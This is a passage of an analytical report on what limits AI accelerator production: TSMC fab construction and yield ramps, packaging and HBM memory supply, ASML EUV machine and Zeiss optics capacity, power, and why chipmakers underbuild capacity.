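| Tool delivery and installation | 16–28 | Clean floor space with working supplies |
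| Qualification and test wafers | 20–30 | For complete wafers, a working tool of every type |
| Volume production, rising to full capacity | 30–48 | Acceptable yield and customers' approval |

The four stages before volume production would take 44 months if done one after another, but overlapping them cuts this to 30. They can't overlap completely, because construction dust would ruin the tools and no wafer can be finished until every type of tool works. A modern fab has about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026), so one late machine can hold up all the others. Once the full sequence works, the fab can sell wafers while more sets of tools are installed to add capacity.

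### Construction times by country

Data from outside TSMC suggest that building can be somewhat faster. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for several hundred fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, a little under two years. Japan averaged 584 days, Taiwan 654, China 701 and the United States 736. American fabs took longer as the period went on, reaching an average of 918 days in the 2010s. Many of these fabs were smaller and simpler than a leading fab today, so Wei's estimate of two to three years is plausible.

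TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months to reach volume production. Construction began in April 2022, with crews working around the clock, and TrendForce reports that volume production started in late 2024. The fab makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips, which need far fewer steps than an accelerator and no EUV machines. In Dresden, TSMC broke ground in August 2024. Saxony's economy minister expects the fab to be complete in about 2027, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *TSMC "AI 수요 폭발로 전세계 20개 팹 건설…그래도 부족* (2026).

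Some schedules are long because the chipmaker chooses to wait. Wei said in October 2025 that work on TSMC's second Kumamoto fab had begun, but that the timing of its ramp-up would depend on customer demand and market conditions. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware listed construction as stalled, after TSMC had switched the plan from 7-nanometre-class chips to N3. TSMC now expects volume production there in 2028.

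### TSMC Arizona

TSMC began building its first fab in Phoenix in April 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. The first tools arrived in December 2022, after 20 months, which is only slightly slower than in the example above. The serious delay was announced in July 2023, when TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, moved the start of production to 2025. He said Arizona had too few skilled workers to install the equipment, which local construction unions disputed. TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

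Volume production began at the end of 2024, slightly ahead of the revised date. Installing and qualifying the tools had taken 22 to 24 months, compared with 14 in the example. In January 2025 Wei also blamed permits, saying that every step in Arizona needed one and that approval took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

| Arizona fab | Construction began | First target for production | Actual or latest date | Time from construction to production |
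|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (N4) | April 2021 | 2024 | Late 2024 | About 3.6 years |
| Second (N3) | By December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 4.7 years |
| Third (N2) | April 2025 | Before 2030 | 2028 at the earliest | 2.7–3.7 years |

The second fab will take about a year longer than the first. In January 2024, TSMC postponed it to 2027 or 2028 and linked its plans partly to US government incentives, so much of the extra time was probably spent waiting. Construction was complete by April 2026, and in October 聯合新聞網 reported that TSMC was installing tools and had brought the start of production forward to the third quarter of 2027.

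The second fab also seems to be moving faster through the stage that delayed the first. TSMC was already installing tools in it in June 2026. If installation began around then, the time from first tools to production will be 13 to 15 months, eight or nine months less than for the first fab. If it began earlier in the year, the improvement is smaller.

The third fab could be the fastest. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reported in October 2025 that TSMC was speeding up its plans for N2 in Arizona, which it had previously promised by the end of the decade. 聯合新聞網 (UDN) now says the third fab could contribute as early as 2028. That is still a forecast, and the first fab ran into trouble with its tools only after the building had gone up more or less on time.

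Even the first fab is still expanding. According to Tom's Hardware, its N4 capacity will rise 1.8-fold in 2026, more than five years after construction began.

In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants. This brings its planned investment there to $265 billion. Wei gave no timetable for the new fabs and said the timing would depend on the market.

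### Why yield takes time to rise

A finished fab on a new node produces many faulty chips at first. Engineers trace a defect to its cause, change one of the steps and run more wafers to see if the change worked. Each full test is slow. Culpium's estimate of four to six months for fabrication and packaging suggests that a wafer spends about four months in the fab. The number of full rounds of correction is then

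rounds per year = 12 ÷ (months in the fab + months to analyse the result)

With four months in the fab and two weeks of analysis, 2.7 rounds fit into a year.

The yield formula given earlier, e^(−A × D), shows how much those rounds matter. Suppose a new process starts with 0.2 defects per square centimetre and each round removes 30% of the remaining defects.

| Rounds | Months | Defects per cm² | Yield of an accelerator die (8 cm²) | Yield of a phone chip (1 cm²) |
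|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 20% | 82% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.14 | 33% | 87% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.10 | 46% | 91% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.07 | 58% | 93% |
| 4 | 18 | 0.05 | 68% | 95% |

After three rounds, the fab gets nearly three times as many working accelerator dies from the same number of wafers, without buying any new tools. It gets only 14% more working phone chips, because most phone chips worked from the start. A young process is therefore much better suited to phones than to accelerators.

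To get around the long wait, engineers can send wafers through only the steps they are studying, move test wafers to the front of every queue, or try several changes on different wafers at once. These methods let them fix more in each round. If each round removed half the defects instead of 30%, the accelerator die would reach a 67% yield after nine months rather than 18. But engineers still need finished wafers, which take months, to confirm that all the changes work together.

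To learn faster on N2, TSMC planned to ramp it in five fab phases (sections of a fab, each with its own cleanroom) during the node's first year. Tom's Hardware describes a shared control system that gives the phases the same recipes and tool settings, so engineers can apply a fix found in one phase to the others. More phases also provide more data on defects in each round. TSMC says it transferred N2 to its fabs 20% faster than N3 and that yields have improved faster too, but it has not published the times or yields behind these claims.

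Engineers at a new N3 fab have much less to learn, because TSMC has made N3 chips in volume since late 2022. They mainly have to match the results of existing fabs, so the speed of the ramp depends more on how quickly tools arrive and pass their tests.

### What money can and cannot shorten

Extra money helps most when it lets a builder do things earlier or at the same time. The builder can pay for night shifts, order tools before the cleanroom is ready, copy an existing design and work on several phases at once. TSMC is doing some of this. In April, Wei said the company was working with its construction firms and equipment suppliers to bring forward cleanrooms and tools.

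Having a building ready before it is needed saves the most time. In the example, a company that already owns a cleanroom could install its first tools at once and reach volume production in 14 months, compared with 30 from bare ground. In the earlier estimate for a fab that makes a gigawatt of chips a year, the building and cleanroom cost $2–3 billion. At 10% interest, keeping them empty for two years would cost $0.4–0.6 billion. In a shortage, starting production one month earlier is estimated to be worth more than that to the whole supply chain. The time saving disappears if the tools are late or the cleanroom does not suit the next node.

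TSMC's recent N3 plans show how preparation can shorten the time between announcing a fab and starting production. In April 2026 it announced a new fab in Tainan, where it already operates a cluster of fabs, with volume production to start in the first half of 2027, nine to 14 months later. In October it announced another N3 fab, due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. If Wei's estimate of two to three years is right, TSMC must have started the first fab well before announcing it, and the second needs at least a prepared site.

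Software can save some time after the tools arrive. TSMC said at its 2026 technology symposium that AI software for comparing and adjusting machine settings had cut more than 20% from the time needed to validate new tools and reach volume production. If the same saving applied to the ten months of qualification in the example, the fab would open about two months sooner.

Spending more does much less to shorten the four months a wafer spends in the fab, and it cannot immediately produce experienced workers. A company can outbid others for people who know how to install chipmaking tools, but that takes them away from another project. New workers need training, and the first Arizona fab suffered because it had too few experienced people to train them.

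Elon Musk's planned Terafab, a project of Tesla and SpaceX, will test whether a newcomer can move faster. According to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), Musk wants a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. He admits the schedule is very uncertain. It allows 13 to 19 months between the test chip and volume production, enough for only three or four full rounds of correction. TSMC has discussed working with the project but insists on operating any fab itself.

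### Twenty fabs at once

TSMC is building far more fabs at once than usual. In September, its senior vice-president Y.C. Hou told an industry conference that the company was building 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* puts the usual number at four or five. Hargreaves Lansdown counts around 25 in progress, perhaps because it includes projects at an earlier stage. Some of these buildings are for packaging, so they will not increase wafer output.

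The number under way says less about future supply than the number TSMC finishes each year. If work continues at a steady pace,

fabs finished per year = fabs under way ÷ years to build each one

With 19 projects under way, each taking two and a half years, TSMC would finish between seven and eight a year, compared with about two a year if it had four or five under way. If crowding stretched each project to three and a half years, TSMC would finish only five or six of the 19 a year, losing more than a quarter of the gain from building so many at once.

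Fab projects risk competing for the same workers and equipment. Hou called the shortage of construction workers the biggest obstacle in both Taiwan and the United States, according to SBS. He also estimated that demand for chipmaking equipment in July was 1.9 times its level at the end of 2025. Xataka's *La IA desborda a TSMC* (2026) concludes that the supply of skilled builders, not money, limits the number of fabs. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, had said in July that he saw no bottlenecks in the expansion plans, but he was talking about the company's preparations with its tool suppliers.

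So far, the dates have held. The second Arizona fab is slightly early, and in October TSMC added a fab to its N3 plans. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since many of the 19 fabs have not yet reached the stage where the first Arizona fab fell behind.

TSMC's count of fab phases shows a smaller increase. According to Tom's Hardware, the company built or converted nine phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. The count includes work inside existing buildings, and it reflects phases TSMC has completed as well as those it has started.

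A new node takes time to bring in much revenue, even when the fabs are ready. TSMC's N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and provided 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. If wafers account for 85% of total revenue, as they did in 2025, quarterly N2 sales rose from about $1.0 billion to $3.2 billion. At the rumoured price of $30,000 a wafer, that is an increase from about 11,000 wafers a month to 35,000.

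These sales are still far below the capacity TSMC is installing. Tom's Hardware estimates that N2 will reach around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, based on TSMC's statement that first-year capacity would be 45% above that of the first version of N3. Part of the gap comes from production time, because wafers sold in the third quarter entered the fab in the spring.

At the symposium, TSMC forecast that N2 capacity would grow by about 70% a year until 2028. Starting from 90,000 wafers a month, that growth would bring capacity to about 150,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Wei told analysts in July that planned growth was now even higher.

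A fast ramp is expensive at first because the new fabs' tools start to depreciate before they produce many good wafers. TSMC expected N2 to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. On third-quarter revenue, that would reduce the quarter's gross profit by $1.4–1.9 billion.

### Faster ways to get more wafers

TSMC needs other sources of wafers until the new fabs open. Wei said in January that the company would rely on higher productivity in 2026 and 2027 (quoted in Stratechery).

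Older production lines are one source of N3 capacity. Tom's Hardware says that N3 uses 85–90% of the same tools as N5, so converting a line is relatively cheap. It is also fairly easy in Tainan, where Fab 18 has four N5 phases and four N3 phases on one site. If the phases are equal in size and the site makes most of TSMC's N3 wafers, converting one N5 phase would add at most 40,000 N3 wafers a month, raising N3 output by about a quarter. The actual gain would be lower because N3 needs more steps than N5.

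Each conversion also reduces the supply of N5 wafers. Nvidia still needs those for Blackwell and Rubin, so conversion helps AI customers only if the displaced wafers were going into something else. TSMC's N5 sales stayed about the same between the first and third quarters of 2026, because total revenue grew quickly enough to offset a fall in N5's share of wafer revenue from 36% to 28%. N3 sales rose by roughly 70% over the same period. Higher prices may explain part of that increase, and may also hide a fall in the number of N5 wafers.

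TSMC can also get more from each tool. It uses software to schedule wafers, reduce idle time and decide when a tool needs cleaning. The possible gain shrinks as the tools get busier. A tool that runs 80% of the time could produce at most 25% more, and one that runs 90% of the time at most 11% more.

Busy tools also make wafers wait longer. In a simple model of a queue with random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to

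u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the tool is busy. Raising u from 80% to 90% more than doubles the wait, and raising it to 95% nearly quintuples it. Fabs plan their work too carefully for the formula to apply exactly, but they face the same trade-off. Pushing the tools harder produces more wafers a month, while each wafer takes longer to finish and engineers wait longer for test results.

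N3 is already close to this limit. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expected N3 to run at more than 100% of its capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can exceed 100% by sending wafers to other fabs to have some layers made there, which Wei describes as flexible capacity across N7, N5 and N3. This works only while those fabs have spare time on the right tools.

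The third source is capacity now used for phone chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of the N3 wafers used for smartphones could make about 700,000 Rubin chips, or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. At 2,300 watts each, those Rubin chips would draw 1.6 gigawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. Expensive memory has weakened demand for cheaper phones, freeing some of these wafers without new construction. But Wei said in April that high-end phones were still selling well, and that TSMC did not favour some customers over others when capacity was tight.

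AI customers could have little N3 capacity left to take from other customers by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. If capacity stayed constant, that shift would give AI customers about 43% more wafers. Taking every remaining N3 wafer after that would add only another 16%. Further growth on N3 would then depend mostly on the new fabs. The first new Tainan fab and the Arizona fab are due to start production in 2027, and the second new Tainan fab and the Kumamoto fab in 2028.

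## The other inputs: lithography machines, memory and packaging

A new fab's wafers become working accelerators only if there is enough memory, packaging and data-centre capacity for them. The input that allows the fewest accelerators sets the industry's yearly output.

The table applies this scarcest-input rule to one possible set of supplies, using Dylan Patel's wafer counts for Nvidia's Rubin chips. The N3 figure assumes that TSMC makes 170,000 wafers a month, within TrendForce's range for the second quarter of 2026, and that 60% of them go to AI chips. The other supply figures are assumptions.

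| Input | Supply in a year | Needed per gigawatt | Gigawatts it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 1,224,000 | 55,000 | 22.3 |
| N5 wafers | 200,000 | 6,000 | 33.3 |
| DRAM wafers | 3,400,000 | 170,000 | **20.0** |
| Packaging | – | – | 25 |
| Data centres | – | – | 24 |

DRAM runs out first, which limits output to 20 gigawatts and leaves 124,000 N3 wafers without memory. Doubling packaging capacity would not increase output. A 10% increase in DRAM would add two gigawatts, but the next 10% would add less than 0.3 gigawatts because N3 wafers would then run out.

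The real limits are a little more flexible than this. Google's and Amazon's chips need a different mix of inputs than Rubin does, so the limit depends on which chips the industry makes. Designers can also use less of a scarce input. Patel says many accelerators run without filling their memory, so some could probably work with less.

The inputs also have to arrive in the right order. Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before. An accelerator that ships at the end of December therefore depends on wafers from early September, and extra wafers made in November would not increase that year's output.

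### How the shortage spread to N3

Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic wafers. It estimated how many of each chip the four companies sold or held in inventory, multiplied that by the wafers, packaging and memory each chip needs, and divided the totals by world supply. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks.

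The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared the four designers' use of packaging with the capacity of TSMC's lines, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. It compared their memory purchases with the value of the whole HBM market, which it based on Micron's estimates of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Accelerators are the main use for HBM, so the four designers would probably buy most of it even in a glut. The price rises of 2026 are better evidence that memory is short.

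Some HBM also went into storage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* could not trace about 38% of the HBM supplied in the fourth quarter of 2024 to the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect.

Logic wafers left AI companies far more room to grow. In 2025, the four designers used roughly 400,000 of the 3.2–3.5 million wafers that Epoch AI counted across the N3 and N5 generations. Much of that room disappeared in 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium 3 and AMD's MI350X were all moving to N3, according to The Decoder. A chip designed for N3 cannot use a spare N5 wafer. Twenty gigawatts of Rubin chips would need 1.1 million N3 wafers, nearly three times the four designers' 2025 total across both generations.

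AI companies can still take N3 wafers from phone makers, but not for much longer. Patel said in March that Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix.

### How quickly packaging grew

Packaging companies also count capacity in wafers, because they assemble many modules on one wafer-sized base before cutting them apart. Epoch AI collected estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity from SemiWiki and TrendForce. The growth rates below use the midpoint of each range.

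| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |

Capacity rose almost fivefold in two years. A company that broke ground on a new fab at the end of 2023 would not have sold any wafers from it by the end of 2025, given the two-and-a-half-year schedule described earlier.

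Packaging is faster to expand because the process is much simpler. The connections between dies are far larger than the features inside them, so packaging doesn't need EUV machines. Companies other than TSMC can also do some of the work, which is why Nvidia has been paying Amkor and SPIL to add capacity.

Packaging capacity grew fast, but Wei was still describing a shortage in July 2026. Even so, packaging capacity is easier to expand within a year than the supply of N3 wafers or memory.

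### Why memory is harder to add

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM. The Decoder reports that it uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the type in Rubin. At four to one, the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin chip would use as much capacity as 1,152 gigabytes of standard DRAM, enough for 96 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each.

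Dwarkesh Patel asked whether accelerators could use ordinary DRAM instead and get three or four times as much memory from the same wafers. Dylan Patel replied that speed matters more than capacity. Data can only enter a processor die along its edges, and an HBM4 stack takes up about 13 millimetres of edge. In that space it transfers 2,048 bits at a time, about ten billion times a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 = 2,560 gigabytes per second

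Ordinary DDR5 memory in the same space transfers 64 to 128 bits at a time, about eight billion times a second, or 64 to 128 gigabytes per second. That is 20 to 40 times slower, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

A slower service could still suit some work. Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus model to a quarter or a fifth if it ran the model at half speed on its existing HBM chips. He thinks Anthropic doesn't do this because customers with valuable work don't want to wait. He may be right about today's buyers, but a long shortage could make slower models more attractive.

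The quickest way to get more memory for AI chips is to divert it from consumer devices. Patel said that phones, PCs and other consumer products used more than half of all memory, and that expensive memory could cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026. If each of those 300 million phones would have held 6 gigabytes, an assumed figure for cheaper models, the drop would free 1.8 billion gigabytes of DRAM. If each gigabyte of HBM4 displaces four gigabytes of that DRAM, this would yield 450 million gigabytes of HBM4, enough for about 1.6 million Rubin chips drawing a total of 3.6 gigawatts. The real gain would be smaller and slower, since memory makers would have to convert production lines and add equipment to stack the dies.

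After that, growth depends on new cleanrooms. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no fabs for several years. Patel said in March that they had started building again only after prices rose, and that a memory fab takes about two years to build. He expected no meaningful new cleanroom space until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, companies are looking for existing buildings, and Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older types of chip.

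Equipment sales suggest that Patel's summary, that there is nowhere to put more tools, is slightly too strong. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says that ASML expects its sales to memory companies to rise by about 75% in 2026. Those companies must have somewhere to put the machines. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of ASML's July call, attributes the growth to added capacity for both HBM and ordinary DRAM, and to newer memory processes that need more lithography steps per wafer. The extra steps can increase the memory on each wafer without a larger building, but they also take up machine capacity without adding wafers.

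The makers expect the shortage to continue for years. SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that chipmakers expected demand for their products to exceed supply through at least 2028. Both are sellers' forecasts, and a supplier negotiating long contracts gains if its customers believe the shortage will last. But the construction dates support the forecasts, because a fab that opens in early 2028 and ramps up for a year or more would not reach full output until 2029 or later.

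Memory makers plan to build DRAM cells in vertical layers, as they already do for the flash memory in phones and laptops. This 3D DRAM could produce more memory from each wafer, and Patel expects it around the end of the decade. It would yield far more bits for each pass through an EUV machine, but existing fabs would have to replace many of their other tools.

### How many EUV machines ASML can make

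Once new buildings open, logic and memory makers will need the same machines to fill them. Patel expects EUV lithography to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. Tom's Hardware's figures show how quickly ASML is increasing production of its standard EUV machines, known as Low-NA.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipments |
| 2026 | About 65 | ASML's plan |
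| 2027 | About 85 | ASML's plan to add 30% |
| 2028 | About 110 | A further 30%, which ASML is studying |

This is faster than Patel predicted. In March he expected about 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, and in August he still expected roughly 100 in 2030. ASML could now pass 100 in 2028, two years earlier. But Fouquet said in October that the planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML is looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase, and some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030.

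ASML has not published higher targets. It will update its long-term outlook in June 2027 (ASML, 2026). The 2027 figure is more reliable than the 2028 figure, though a second 30% increase would still be smaller than this year's planned rise of almost 50%.

Much of the near-term growth should come from faster assembly. ASML wants to cut the time it takes to put a machine together from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов* (2026), a Russian technology report. The same floor space could then produce

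22 ÷ 16 = 1.38 to 22 ÷ 15 = 1.47

times as many machines, which is more than enough for the 2027 increase. Reaching 110 machines would take 1.7 times the 2026 output, so ASML would need other improvements too. StatementDog's summary says both increases fit inside ASML's existing buildings. The company began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, but a campus started so recently is unlikely to add much before the end of the decade.

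ASML tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then reassembles and retests it. Patel says this takes many months, so some of the machines that ASML ships in 2028 will not start production until 2029.

### Why the mirrors are slow

ASML can assemble machines only as fast as its suppliers deliver the parts. Patel lists four main components: the light source, the stage that moves the wafer, the stage that moves the mask (the stencil for the circuit pattern), and the optics. The supply of all four has to grow together, because the scarcest component limits how many machines ASML can build, just as the scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be made.

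The German company Carl Zeiss makes the optics. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine focuses it with curved mirrors, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A small error in the curve or the coating can ruin the pattern on the wafer. Based on Patel's figure of about 18 mirrors per machine, Zeiss would have to make about 1,170 for this year's 65 machines and about 1,980 for 110.

The Russian report gives several reasons why production is hard to speed up. A single mirror can take months to make. Zeiss then checks the surface to a fraction of a nanometre inside vacuum chambers that weigh more than 150 tonnes. Only two sites in the world, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, produce these optics. ASML's annual report named Zeiss's capacity as the limit on how many lithography machines ASML could make. Few people know how to do the work, and Patel guesses that Zeiss employs fewer than a thousand of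 them.

Zeiss is also starting to make optics for ASML's next type of machine, High-NA EUV, which prints finer patterns. Each optical column has more than 40,000 parts and weighs about 12 tonnes. Intel and Samsung plan to start using High-NA machines in 2028, but TSMC does not plan to use them until 2030 or 2031. Zeiss's specialists will therefore probably have to divide their time between the new and existing optics before the new ones help to make many accelerators.

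New buildings have been slow too. Zeiss broke ground on its Oberkochen expansion in May 2022, and employees moved into the first new building, which contains offices, in July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). The whole project is opening in stages and will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. Zeiss is also building another plant in Wetzlar.

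Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026) reported in August that Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor division, is confident these projects will let the company meet demand. Zeiss sells its EUV optics to ASML, so it can deliver everything in ASML's current plan and chipmakers can still be short of machines if they want more than the plan includes. Patel said in August that Zeiss had only recently accepted that it would need to supply 100 machines a year by 2030.

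ASML has helped to pay for Zeiss's expansion. By the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss €1.91 billion and paid another €1.19 billion in advance for future optics. Patel thinks an offer of $10 billion would substantially increase mirror production, but he doesn't expect anyone to make one before 2029. Even then, Zeiss would need buildings, test chambers and trained staff before it could add the new capacity.

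### Converting machines into gigawatts

Patel's estimate of three and a half EUV machines per gigawatt comes from a short calculation:

1. An N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes.
2. The N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes. That is an average of five for each of those wafers.
3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, which gives 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 = 591,000 passes a year.
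4. Two million divided by 591,000 is 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

These would cost about $0.95 billion at the average price in ASML's third quarter, when it sold 17 machines for $4.59 billion. Patel's figure was $1.2 billion because he assumed a higher price.

The speed is the least certain number. Tom's Hardware says that ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260. These ratings are maximums, and some layers take longer because they need a stronger exposure. Many of the machines already in fabs are also older and slower. Patel said he left out improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. The table shows how much the assumed speed matters for the 110 machines that ASML may make in 2028, if all of them went to AI chips.

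| Wafers exposed per hour | Machines needed for 1 GW a year | Yearly output that 110 machines would add |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 3.4 | 33 GW |
| 150 (assumed) | 1.7 | 65 GW |
| 230 (ASML's rating) | 1.1 | 100 GW |

A figure of 75 looks too low for new machines, because it is less than a third of their rated speed. If the true figure is nearer 150, lithography will limit AI chip production later than Patel expects, or not at all.

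EUV machines keep working for many years, so the last column shows how much yearly output can rise. Patel counted 250–300 machines in use in March and expected about 700 by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 could produce 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week would require 182 machines, about a quarter of the 700.

Not all EUV machines will be available for AI chips, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers need chips made with EUV too. ASML's plan implies about 535 machines by the end of 2028, assuming 275 at the start of 2026 and no retirements. Patel expects the industry to add roughly 70 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, which would occupy 245 machines at his cautious speed, or 46% of the total. Whether EUV becomes the limit depends on how many machines other products need and whether the machines are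 in fabs that can make the chips AI needs.

Chipmakers can also speed up the machines they own. ASML sells upgrades that let a machine process more wafers per hour without taking up more floor space. A 10% improvement across 275 machines would add as much capacity as about 27 average machines, more than ASML sold in the third quarter.

A more drastic way around the shortage would be to make accelerators on older processes that don't need EUV, as Chinese companies do with 7-nanometre chips. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this for TSMC's old fabs. Dylan Patel thinks it could happen if computing becomes valuable enough, but he expects the chips to perform much worse than their calculations per second imply. Large models run across many chips, and smaller, weaker dies have to exchange more data over slow connections.

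As an example, Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can be about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips on some models, although both use the same generation of process. This partly supports the opposite view, because if better networking and design produced that gain without a new process, a new chip on an old process should get some of it too. Patel accepts that some of the improvements would carry over, but not all.

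### Power and buildings

A shortage of electricity or data-centre space can leave chips idle after they have been paid for. At the rent in the earlier payback example, the owner loses about $2,600 a month on each idle GB300, or roughly $1.3 billion a month for a gigawatt of them. Patel said in March that several cloud companies were delivering less capacity than promised because of data-centre delays.

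Accelerators that draw one gigawatt need a power supply of 1.2 to 1.3 gigawatts, because cooling and transmission use some of the electricity. The power plant has to be larger still, with spare capacity to cover generators that are down for maintenance.

Patel nevertheless expects power to be easier to expand than chip production. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but he counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. Data centres can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Most of these alternatives cost more than a grid connection, but owners can afford them because electricity is a small part of an accelerator's cost, as in the payback example.

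Permits and grid rules could still delay individual sites. Patel thinks about half of the capacity added toward the end of the decade will generate its own power to avoid these delays.

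## Why high prices have not brought capacity sooner

AI laboratories and cloud companies would gain far more from extra wafers and memory than it would cost to build the fabs to make them. But foundries, memory makers and toolmakers decide how much to build, and they must do so years before they know what customers will want. They receive only part of the value of the finished accelerators but bear most of the loss if a new fab stands idle.

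### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses money on each unsold paper and misses a profit on each customer who arrives after the papers run out.

A foundry faces the same choice when it adds capacity. As an illustration, suppose a unit of capacity costs 3, and its output sells for 5 after materials and other running costs. The foundry earns a margin of 2 if customers want the unit and loses 3 if they don't. If p is the chance that existing capacity will already meet all demand, one more unit has a chance p of standing idle. The foundry should keep building until the expected gain from another unit equals the expected loss:

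(1 − p) × 2 = p × 3

Solving for p gives the general rule:

p = margin lost per missing unit ÷ (margin lost per missing unit + cost of an idle unit)

Here p is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%, so a foundry that makes the best decision for itself will leave some customers short 60% of the time.

The other companies in the chain also earn money from each wafer. If the whole chain's margin is 10, its best value of p is 10 ÷ (10 + 3), or 77%. Suppose demand in 2029 is equally likely to be anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000 wafers a month. The table compares the two decisions.

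| | Best for the foundry | Best for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, wafers a month | 140,000 | 177,000 |
| Chance of a shortage | 60% | 23% |
| Average unmet demand | 18,000 | 2,600 |
| Average idle capacity | 8,000 | 29,600 |

Building the larger amount would lower the foundry's expected profit by 14%. The rest of the chain would gain 3.6 times what the foundry would lose, so it could compensate the foundry and still be better off.

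Unlike unsold newspapers, spare fab capacity can be used later. If demand keeps growing, a fab that opens too early may stand idle for only a year or two, which is a reason to build more than in the example. But customers with no other supplier will often wait, so the foundry loses less from a shortage than in the example.

### What TSMC has spent

TSMC's capex barely grew in the first years of the AI boom. Most of the capex figures below come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), which gives totals of $167 billion for 2021–25 and $101 billion for 2023–25. Subtraction gives the amounts for 2021–22 and 2023. The 2026 revenue figure assumes the 44% growth TSMC now expects.

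| Year | Capex | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 together | $66 billion | $133 billion | 50% |
| 2023 | $30 billion | $69 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion | About $176 billion | 34–36% |

Since 2024, TSMC's capital spending has grown roughly in line with its sales. The company spends a much smaller share of revenue on new capacity than it did in 2021 and 2022, even though the shortage is now worse.

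Wei fears building too much. In January, according to Stratechery, he told analysts that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless spending would be "a big disaster". The budget then was $52–56 billion.

By July TSMC had raised its planned capital spending to $60–64 billion, but Wei still distrusted his customers' forecasts. He said he believed each customer individually, yet "all the truth together is not a truth". Three laboratories may each honestly and reasonably expect to win half of a market, but if they all order chips accordingly, their orders will add up to 150% of it.

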